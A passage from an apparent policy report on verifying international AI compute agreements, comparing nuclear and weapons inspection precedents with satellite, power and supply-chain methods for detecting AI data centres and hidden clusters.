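New START, which took effect in 2011, kept a database, notifications and inspections but dropped the permanent monitors at Votkinsk. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* calls the newer system less costly and complex. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defended it by calculating that its 18 inspections a year achieved as much as 28 under START I, with 35 sites to cover instead of 70. That is a fair defense of the visits to missile sites, but such visits cannot show how many missiles a factory has made. Russia suspended its participation on 21 February 2023, according to the website Russian strategic nuclear forces, and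 the treaty expired three years later. American inspectors no longer have a right to read the identifiers that are presumably still on the missiles.

### Balancing the books on nuclear material

Uranium and plutonium often take the form of gas, liquid or powder, which cannot carry a serial number. The IAEA accounts for them by weight. It divides a plant into areas and draws up a balance for each one at intervals:

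1. The operator measures everything in the area at the start. This is the beginning inventory, *PB*.
2. Over the following months the operator records everything that comes in, *X*, and everything that goes out, *Y*.
3. *PB* + *X* − *Y* gives the book inventory, the amount that should now be there.
4. The operator measures everything again to get the ending inventory, *PE*, and inspectors check a sample of the records and measurements.
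5. Subtracting the ending inventory from the book inventory gives the material unaccounted for, or MUF.

The formula, as the US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* gives it, is

MUF = (*PB* + *X* − *Y*) − *PE*

In an area that holds only separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. In an area that handles loose material, inspectors expect some MUF even when nobody has stolen anything, because scales and chemical analyses are slightly inaccurate and some material sticks to the inside of pipes.

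Inspectors judge how much missing material would matter by the significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they are not the same as the critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. The agency also sets a detection time, the longest that may pass between a diversion and its discovery.

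Suppose a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium. It takes in 8,000 kg and ships out 7,950 kg, so the book inventory is 250 kg. The operator measures 230 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities.

Whether 20 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF) is alarming depends on the accuracy of the measurements. If the standard error of the whole balance is 1% of the plutonium handled, or 80 kg, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Inspectors who want no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm would have to ignore any MUF below about 132 kg (1.645 standard errors). A theft would have to be twice that large for them to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

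| Plant | Plutonium handled in a year | Standard error | Loss that inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 1% error | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg | 33 |
| Large, 0.25% error | 8,000 kg | 20 kg | 66 kg | 8 |
| Small, 1% error | 80 kg | 0.8 kg | 2.6 kg | 0.3 |

A 1% measurement error is harmless in the small plant but could hide enough plutonium for dozens of bombs in the large one. Even if the large plant's measurements were four times more accurate, eight bombs' worth could disappear before inspectors had a good chance of noticing.

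More frequent balances help a little. The large plant handles about 667 kg a month, so a 1% error is under 7 kg and inspectors would probably notice a loss of 22 kg. But a thief could take 5 kg a month, staying below the alarm level each time, and have 60 kg after a year. Statisticians can look for a run of small losses, which works well if the errors are random but much less well if one instrument always reads slightly high. Operators also dislike frequent balances because they may have to stop the plant and empty its pipes.

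Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras as well as arithmetic. Once they have measured and sealed a drum, they do not need to measure it again while the seal is intact. The IAEA calls this unbroken record of where tracked items are "continuity of knowledge". It saves a great deal of work, but one long gap can force inspectors to start again.

### How growth medium exposed Al Hakam

A material balance does not have to be precise if the discrepancy is large enough. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Its inspectors visited Al Hakam, the supposed animal-feed factory, but their visits did not establish what the plant was for. According to CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, one team's internal report in 1994 concluded that the site could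 not be used to produce biological weapons, which infuriated some team members and UNSCOM analysts.

The plant did have some odd features, which the United Nations (1995) listed in a report that April. The animal house had fine filters on both the incoming and outgoing air, which an ordinary feed plant would not need. The layout and security were more typical of a military site, and no foreign contractor had ever been there. Iraq had also falsified the paperwork for a fermenter, claiming that it would go to another site. Iraq said the filters were there to stop animal diseases spreading. Other features might also have had innocent explanations that a visit could not rule out.

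According to the Federation of American Scientists, UNSCOM reviewed everything it knew in the autumn of 1994 and tried to draw up a material balance of the equipment and growth medium that Iraq had acquired. Growth medium is the nutrient in which laboratories grow microbes. Iraq had imported nearly 39,000 kg of it in 1988. Iraq said the medium was for diagnostic tests in hospitals, but it also declared that its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. At that rate the imports would have lasted about 195 years, although the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five.

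The packaging was also unsuitable for hospitals. Medium spoils soon after the container is opened, so hospitals normally buy it in packs of 0.1 to 1 kg, but Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kg. The shipment lacked the types of medium that hospitals use most, and the types it contained were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin.

UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes to explain. Iraq said it had sent that quantity to hospitals in 1989 and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the war, along with the records. By this account, none had gone to any region that had escaped the riots. Iraq produced documents to support part of the story and later admitted that officials had "recreated" them. (A later account by Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, a former UNSCOM inspector, summarised in The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*,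 gives 42 tonnes imported and 20 missing.)

On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and made large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. UNSCOM's final report, quoted in *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, attributed the admission to the evidence about growth medium. Iraq also had a political motive, because it wanted sanctions lifted. Its deputy prime minister had offered to address the biological question if the prospects for that looked good.

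The balance showed that Iraq had probably grown something on an industrial scale, but not what it had done with the product. Iraq continued to deny putting any agent into weapons until General Hussein Kamel Hassan, who had run many of the programmes, fled to Jordan in August. Ten days later, Iraqi officials admitted to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads, as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) records. They also directed inspectors to a farm where a locked chicken house held boxes containing well over half a million pages of documents.

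Inspectors also could not work out exactly how much agent Iraq had made. They suspected that Iraq had adjusted its production figures in the summer of 1995 to make it look as if the missing growth medium was accounted for. UNSCOM later estimated that Iraq might have made two to four times as much anthrax and botulinum toxin as it declared.

The method suited Iraq unusually well. A biological weapons programme does not normally need enough raw material to attract attention, but Iraq's civilian biotechnology industry was so small that it had no plausible use for 39 tonnes of growth medium. The same order might have gone unnoticed in a country with several large vaccine makers. Iraq had also bought the medium abroad, so foreign suppliers and their governments could help to reconstruct the purchases. If Iraq had made its own, inspectors would have had only Iraqi records to work from.

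### Tags, cameras and a false starting count

UNSCOM also had to stop Iraq from rebuilding its weapons programmes with equipment it was allowed to keep. Full biological monitoring began in April 1995, and by October it covered 79 sites. Only five of these had played a significant part in the weapons programme. The rest included 35 research and university sites and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies.

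Inspectors listed the dual-use equipment at each site, such as fermenters and dryers, and tagged it. Iraq had to tell them when it moved, modified or bought such equipment. A team based in Baghdad checked the lists, mostly without warning, and cameras at three sites recorded changes in how the equipment was used. UNSCOM applied much the same system to chemical plants and missile factories. More than 120 pieces of missile-related equipment carried tamper-proof tags or labels, and over 40 cameras watched 16 missile facilities.

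The system caught some violations. In June and July 1995, chemical inspectors found that Iraq had moved and used four major pieces of tagged equipment at two sites without permission, and made Iraq put the equipment back. That spring, UNSCOM had told Iraq to stop using machines Iraq had bought to make banned rocket engines. The cameras showed that Iraq was still making missile parts with them, and UNSCOM had the machines destroyed by the end of July.

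Inspectors also tagged the short-range missiles that Iraq could keep, to make sure nobody extended their range. Three times a year, UNSCOM chose 10% of these missiles, and Iraq had to present them. If the choice was random and Iraq had modified five missiles, the chance that at least one of the five would be chosen within a year was about 79%. The inspectors did not have to visit every missile unit to achieve this.

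Checks on equipment and materials depend on a complete list, and Iraq had supplied false ones. In 1992 it declared that it had destroyed 89 banned missiles the previous year. It had actually destroyed 83, and had inflated the number partly to hide that it was making its own engines. When this came out in 1995, UNSCOM reported that it had no firm basis for a reliable count of Iraq's banned missiles. Iraq's disclosures about its biological weapons also cast doubt on its chemical accounts, because it had previously declared the biological bombs and warheads as chemical ones.

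Kraatz-Wadsack, who helped launch and run the biological monitoring, judges that it deterred Iraq from restarting banned work from 1995 to 1998. Her role gives her an interest in that conclusion, but nobody has found evidence of prohibited biological activity in Iraq during those years. She credits unannounced visits by a resident team more than any instrument. UNSCOM could go anywhere in the country and had its own surveillance aircraft, powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated state under sanctions. UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, and inspectors did not return until November 2002.

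### Centrifuge parts in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), used equipment tracking because small enrichment plants are hard to find. A secret plant would need many centrifuges, each with a rotor tube, the thin cylinder that spins. Some designs join several tubes with thin, flexible connectors called bellows. Both parts must withstand enormous forces, so ordinary workshops cannot easily make them.

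Iran gave the IAEA an initial inventory of its centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows, which inspectors checked by counting and numbering the parts. It also declared the workshops and specialised machines that made these parts, and let the agency monitor both with cameras and seals. Iran put its surplus centrifuges into monitored storage at Natanz and could take them out only to replace machines that had failed. If the record was complete, Iran could not equip a secret plant from its declared workshops or stores without the IAEA noticing a shortage.

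The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and on 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring measures. Iran agreed to leave the monitoring equipment running, with the recordings under seal in Iran. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) explains that the agency hoped to recover its continuity of knowledge by watching the recordings if Iran returned to the deal.

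A gap in the monitoring record opened within months, when an incident at a workshop in Karaj in June 2021 damaged some of the IAEA's equipment and destroyed data. The agency installed new cameras there in December, but it could not rule out that Iran had made parts in between. It still thought the remaining recordings would let it check whether a future Iranian declaration was consistent with the evidence.

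By June 2022, Britain, France and Germany were warning that nobody outside Iran knew how many centrifuges it had built or where they were, according to Iran International's *Europeans Condemn Iran Nuclear Advance* (2022). Iran then told the IAEA to remove the 27 cameras used to monitor the nuclear deal and two instruments that measured uranium enrichment and heavy-water production. Inspectors began removing the cameras on 9 June. The agency said it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the cameras were reinstalled within three or four weeks. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that Iran could meanwhile make new centrifuges and send them to unknown places, according to The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*.

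The cameras were not reinstalled, and in May 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge on the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and that "it will not be possible to restore" it. The next month, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Israel also hit at least three centrifuge workshops. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (2)* (2025) noted that the agency's cameras had once monitored one of these workshops, in Isfahan. The strikes may have destroyed many centrifuges, but without a total from before the strikes, inspectors cannot work out how many survive.

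The record of uranium was much better when the bombing began. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. It had about 8,600 kg more at lower enrichment levels as UF6. The 60% material contains roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Grossi warned that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

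Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should verify such highly enriched material every month, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). By November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months. Iran had let them into most of its undamaged facilities at least once by February 2026, but a second round of American and Israeli attacks began at the end of that month. Since then the agency has reported inspections only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

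Satellite images provide little of the missing information. The IAEA saw regular traffic in them around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed much of the 60% material was there. The agency also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not confirm its purpose.

Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

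In the same report, the IAEA said it was "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted no declared nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). The agency did not conclude that Iran had diverted any. Iran replied that it could not discuss restarting inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks.

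The IAEA may be able to repair its record of Iran's uranium much more fully than its record of Iran's centrifuges. If Iran presents its uranium, inspectors can weigh and analyse it and compare the result with the figures for June 2025. The strikes may have buried or scattered some of it, so a shortfall would be hard to interpret, but inspectors would at least know its size. If Iran presents 5,000 centrifuges, inspectors will have no reliable total to compare them with, because they don't know how many parts Iran's workshops have made since 2021. To estimate a total, they would need production records, purchases of raw materials and interviews with staff, much as UNSCOM did in Iraq.

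### When tracking equipment works

Equipment tracking works best when the equipment has few makers, each item can be identified, the initial inventory is reliable and the record is unbroken. None of the regimes met all four conditions for long.

| What inspectors tracked | Few makers | Identifiable items | Sound opening inventory | Unbroken record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile missiles under START I | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Until the treaty expired in 2009 |
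| Plutonium in a large plant | Yes | No | Yes, within measurement error | While inspectors have access |
| Dual-use equipment in Iraq | Partly | Yes | No | Until UNSCOM left in 1998 |
| Centrifuge parts in Iran | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as is known | Until 2021 |

The number of makers matters because inspectors can watch a handful of factories continuously but not thousands of machine shops. That number can grow as technology spreads. If Kemp is right that almost any state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help, a violator could avoid the watched workshops and make simpler rotors elsewhere, though it would have to settle for an older design and build a separate supply chain.

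Inspectors can count identifiable items exactly, so they can detect a single missing missile however many others there are. At a large plant, by contrast, 20 kg of missing plutonium can fall within the measurement error. AI chips are also separate items and share the missiles' advantage. But each identifying number has to stay with its item. If someone can move a tag to a dummy or strip a machine for parts, inspectors may find every number in its place and still miss a diversion.

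An opening inventory is easiest to get right before an item has spread widely. Inspectors who arrive late depend on the state's own account of the past, which Iraq falsified in many ways. Outside records, especially foreign suppliers' sales records, can help inspectors check that account. Even a false inventory has some value if the state has to keep its story consistent, because each later discovery gives inspectors another discrepancy to pursue. But reaching the truth this way is slow, and in Iraq it took UNSCOM four years and the help of a defector.

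A gap in the record does the most harm when factories keep running. If inspectors lose access to a fixed stock of numbered missiles for a year, they can come back and read the numbers again. But if the factory kept making missiles during that year, they cannot learn how many new ones exist by recounting the old ones. The cameras in Iran's workshops were therefore more important than those on its stored centrifuges, which inspectors had already counted.

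Even a perfect inventory does not show what a fermenter or a centrifuge is making. UNSCOM monitored how Iraq used its tagged machines through cameras and unannounced visits, and the IAEA had an instrument at Natanz that measured the uranium's enrichment level. Both agencies needed continuing access to the sites where the machines were running.

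## Can AI data centres be found from outside?

The largest AI data centres are much easier to find than a centrifuge hall. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power (the electricity available to computing equipment, excluding cooling), according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. That is about 6,500 times what a 1,000-square-metre centrifuge hall would draw. Nearly all of this power turns into heat, and the equipment that expels the heat usually stands outdoors.

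By November 2026, Epoch AI's public database covered 96 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 19.6 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Epoch AI compiled the database from satellite images, permits, news reports and company statements, without any right to enter the buildings.

Large sites may also hold most of the computing that an agreement would need to cover. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about a proposed US-Chinese agreement called Plan A, put about 99% of AI computing in large data centres that governments could declare. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing on 3 December 2026 (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%), up from about 15% when the database launched with 13 American sites (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). The uncovered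 sites are not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the biggest ones and is still expanding beyond the United States.

### What a satellite can see

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, placed on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside the building. In the United States, the substation connecting the site to the grid looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables. A warehouse may cover as much ground, but trucks and loading areas line its edges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. These patterns vary by country, and in the United Arab Emirates, for example, operators may put substations indoors because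 of the heat.

Analysts usually need a hint about where to look. Epoch AI's researchers, for example, read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked through images of the county, spotted a large area of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings on it from an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, coming across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for part of a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio.

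The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even a very large building may look too generic to recognise. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI. Image analysts therefore largely depend on others to tell them where to look, as did the inspectors at Natanz, who learned a great deal once they knew where to go.

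Construction is easier to follow than operation. In April 2025, the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data centre at Ajman were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but outsiders could use the images to check its claim.

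Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so satellites have many chances to photograph a new one. Images taken before the roof goes on may even show the planned layout of the racks. A state that put its chips in an existing building would avoid much of this exposure.

### Estimating capacity from cooling equipment

Epoch AI estimates how much computing a site holds in four steps:

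1. Analysts identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans.
2. A statistical model gives the capacity of each unit from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. Epoch AI based the model on the specifications of hundreds of products.
3. The analysts multiply this capacity by the number of units. They then divide by an overhead, because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is the IT power.
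4. They divide the IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. If they do not know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner had recently acquired.

Analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, on one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. The two figures are close, but the comparison tests only the estimate of cooling capacity. Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Google Omaha*, lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building, so an operator may install far more cooling than the chips need.

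Epoch AI has been able to check the model against a known cooling capacity only twice, and both estimates were almost exact. Where it had other figures to compare with, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures, though Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated to have 100 MW of IT power probably has between 71 and 140 MW.

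Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model produced an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 GW. Amazon's standard building is a more serious problem for verifying a limit, because it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. A large cluster can therefore lack the most useful visible sign even when nobody is trying to hide it, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

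These methods are too rough to enforce a tight limit on computing, but they can show whether a declared site is about as big as its owner claims. Images work better for things an analyst can count directly. At the Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from an aeroplane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in a satellite image from October.

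### How detection falls with size

Most of this experience comes from very large sites. The Federation of American Scientists looked mainly at data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW, and Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for AI agreements. Six include satellite surveillance, but none assesses whether detection still works as sites get smaller, so Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how the outward signs change with size.

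| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Share of US commercial buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground | 43% of those above 18,500 square metres, 3% of the rest |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a pad | 3% |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% |

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, and its row of large cooling towers looks odd beside such a small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers look like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 100, the whole data centre fits into a 12-metre container and has no distinctive cooling equipment.

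The size of the cooling equipment explains better than the percentages why detection should become so much harder between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents. Cooling towers are as rare on small and medium-sized buildings as chillers are on commercial buildings generally. But cooling towers for 10 MW are out of proportion to a 2,000-square-metre building, whereas a 1 MW chiller is normal for many businesses.

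Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 for recognising data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

This is weak evidence for a detection limit of 10 MW. A classifier that finds 40% of small sites would miss four in a row about 13% of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure comes from a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

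Recognising known data centres is easier than searching a country for unknown ones, because in a search analysts must also rule out nearly every hospital, factory and supermarket. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of a million ordinary buildings, they would have 10,000 false leads to investigate.

Electricity records could help narrow the list of possible sites. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, but a data centre's demand is high and steady. Smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run continuously, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137. A 10 MW load would be noticeable but not conclusive, and a 0.1 MW load would be lost among millions of ordinary customers. Inspectors would also need electricity companies to cooperate, which a government with something to hide might forbid.

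Thermal images can be taken without anyone's cooperation. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips run constantly. The company SatVu launched a thermal satellite in March 2026 that can distinguish details as small as 3.5 metres. The approach looks promising because a 10 MW data centre occupying 2,000 square metres gives off about 5,000 watts per square metre, roughly 30 times as much as a centrifuge hall. But the Federation of American Scientists leaves it to future research, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not test it.

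### One hidden site among thousands

Small data centres also make a search harder because they far outnumber large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten quote a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, with 70% confidence. Pilz and Heim put the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. The estimate for large sites is probably too low, because it misses some company-owned and Chinese data centres, and the construction boom has continued since 2023.

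Suppose that one of the 1,325 large data centres contains a secret AI cluster and inspectors choose 50 at random to visit. Under the sampling formula, their chance of choosing the right one is

1 − (1 − 1/1,325)^50 ≈ 3.7%

If the secret cluster could be in any of 30,000 data centres, the chance falls to

1 − (1 − 1/30,000)^50 ≈ 0.17%

or about one in 600.

If only one site is in violation, the chance of finding it is roughly the share of sites inspectors visit. For a 95% chance, they would need to visit about 1,260 of the large data centres, or about 28,500 of those on the longer list. At the OPCW's 2024 rate of 200 industry inspections a year, that would take about six years for the large sites and more than 140 years for the longer list.

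Random visits are useful for checking declared sites but are a poor way to find a hidden one. If images, electricity records and tips narrowed the 1,325 sites to 100 that included the hidden one, the same 50 visits would have a 50% chance of finding it.

### More computing from the same power

Satellites can detect a data centre's cooling equipment, whose size depends on how much power the site uses. An AI agreement would more likely limit computing than power, and the amount of computing per megawatt is rising quickly as chips improve. In Epoch AI's figures for Google Omaha, each building adds 79 MW of IT power, but the later ones provide more computing because they use newer chips.

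| Building | Opening date | H100-equivalents added | H100-equivalents per 10 MW | Power for 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 5,100 | 20 MW |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 6,100 | 16 MW |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 14,100 | 7.1 MW |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 38,500 | 2.6 MW |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 50,800 | 2.0 MW |

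The computing power that 10 MW can support nearly tripled between Google's first Omaha building and its third. If Epoch AI's projections are right, it will have increased tenfold by mid-2028. The largest site that Clymer's classifier missed had a capacity of 3.2 MW, which would support about 1,600 H100-equivalents with the chips in the first building and about 16,000 with those projected for the fifth.

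The projections depend on chips that Google has not yet installed, and Epoch AI infers many of the chip types. A secret site might also have to use older chips if an agreement tracked new ones. Still, with a 10 MW detection limit, an undetected site could already run more than 10,000 H100-equivalents of recent chips, and that number will rise unless detection improves. How much this matters depends on what someone could do with a cluster of that size.

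### Underwater, underground and disguised sites

The limits above assume that the owner is not trying to hide the cluster. An owner could hide one in sealed containers on the seabed, where the water would cool it and satellites could not photograph it. Microsoft ran an experimental module with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial modules off Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model this way on 100,000 H100-equivalents.

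They found that power and cooling would be manageable. The cluster would need perhaps 75 to 100 containers and 150 to 200 MW of power, which existing types of submarine cable can carry. Repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 H100s would have one every half hour. Technicians often have to clean or reconnect network parts by hand, which they cannot do inside a sealed container on the seabed. A state could install a lot of spare equipment, but would have to accept high costs and long delays.

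A finished underwater site would be hard to detect. Waste heat would be noticeable in shallow, calm water, but in most open coastal waters currents would dilute it until the temperature change was smaller than the sea's natural variation. Underwater microphones would need to be within roughly 5 to 20 km of the site, which would usually put them inside the state's territorial waters. They would pick up the hum of electrical transformers, but wind farms and pumping stations make a similar noise.

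Building the underwater site would be much harder to hide. It would require specialised shipyards, and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Satellites can monitor the shipyards and track the ships. Later repairs would probably bring ships back to the same place. Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater data centres are possible but an unlikely way to evade an agreement, because hiding a data centre on land would be easier.

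An underground cluster would be much easier to repair than an underwater one, and a state could pass off its construction as mining or civil engineering. The three authors judge that a data centre disguised as an ordinary industrial building would be simpler still, because deliveries and staff would not stand out. Both might be easier to detect than an underwater site once they were running, but their construction would attract less attention.

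Underground data centres already exist as an expensive niche. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) reports that drone strikes on Amazon facilities have prompted discussion of moving others below ground. An owner could therefore have a legitimate reason to build underground, and doing so would not by itself prove a violation. Vibration sensors could help confirm a suspicion, but they have to be close to the site, so they are little use for searching a country. Building underground does not guarantee secrecy, however. Western intelligence agencies were already watching the Fordow plant, which is inside a mountain, when Iran declared it.

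Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out that a determined state has hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest of these would be difficult to hide. The state could keep a site out of electricity companies' records by generating power there, and could disguise it from satellites. Sales records would not rule out such a site either, because about a million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips may remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. Many of those chips probably belong to smaller companies with nothing to hide, but a tenth of them would be enough for a secret cluster of 100,000.

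The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, has published a similar estimate. As quoted by a commenter on *additional research for plan a*, it says that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before an agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. If the world had 20 million chips, that would be 20,000 to 280,000 of them. The range is an 80% confidence interval from the group's own modelling. The group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

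### Builders, suppliers and informants

A secret site needs people and equipment as well as a building. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that data centres use many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records and public statements could reveal a hidden one. They also suggest that inspectors compare a building with its design information, as the IAEA does, which could help ensure that a declared data centre has no hidden room with extra chips.

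*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure channels and strong incentives for whistleblowers. It also proposes that intelligence agencies identify people likely to join a secret project and run sting operations to catch researchers and chip owners willing to take part. It compares this work to past searches for secret weapons programmes. The comparison is fair, since outsiders revealed Natanz and suppliers' records helped to expose Al Hakam. However, Baker and colleagues expect that well-concealed clusters whose operators maintain strong security would be hard to find with their methods.

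Several weak detection methods can be effective together if they are independent. Suppose satellites, suppliers and informants each have a 30% chance of exposing a site within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and over two years it rises to 88%. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show why a state that hid a site from satellites could not assume it would stay secret.

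All three methods are less likely to detect a smaller data centre, because it has less visible equipment, buys fewer components and employs fewer people who might talk. If each method had only a 5% chance of detecting a site in a given year, the combined chance would be about 14% a year. The cumulative chance would pass 50% within five years, but a training run can finish in a few months.

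## How easily are data centres and chip clusters converted?

An owner who already has a building with a large power supply can skip much of the construction that satellites would otherwise reveal. An operator with a working AI cluster may be able to skip all of it, because switching the cluster from permitted to forbidden work may require no new equipment.

### Bitcoin mines and factories

A Bitcoin mine is a building full of specialised chips that earn cryptocurrency by repeating one calculation. Its most valuable asset is often its connection to the power grid. Tully (2026), in *Meet “Captain Keel,” the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner*, describes how the Canadian miner Bitfarms, now called Keel Infrastructure, reached that conclusion. In March 2024 a rival, Core Scientific, agreed to turn a mine in Texas into an AI data centre for the cloud company CoreWeave. Bitfarms adopted a similar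 strategy of demolishing its mines, selling the chips and building new plants on the same sites.

There is a strong financial incentive to convert Bitcoin mines into AI data centres. According to DAS INVESTMENT's *Strom schlägt Coin*, the stock market values an AI data centre at about $30 million per megawatt and a Bitcoin miner at $4.5 million. *A top data center provider is spending $500 million* (Amir, 2026) reports that the developer AiOnX paid $500 million for a large stake in a miner whose sites it plans to convert. Because there are so many commercial reasons to convert a mine, an inspector cannot treat a conversion as a sign of bad intent.

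When a cryptocurrency mine is converted into an AI data centre, the power connection, the land and sometimes the hall can stay, but the mining chips must be replaced because they cannot run AI models. Unlike mining chips, AI chips working on one task also need fast links to each other. According to DAS INVESTMENT, mines have simple air cooling and little backup power. Nvidia's GB200 systems need liquid cooling and draw over 100 kW per rack, compared with 5 to 15 kW for a traditional server rack.

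These requirements are less strict than they sound. IREN, another former Bitcoin specialist, is putting recent Nvidia chips into its existing air-cooled halls, using servers that pack fewer chips into each rack. Backup power is partly a commercial requirement, because paying customers expect the cluster to be available almost all the time. A state in a hurry could accept interruptions and restart from saved copies of its work.

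IREN's announcements give an idea of the time and cost:

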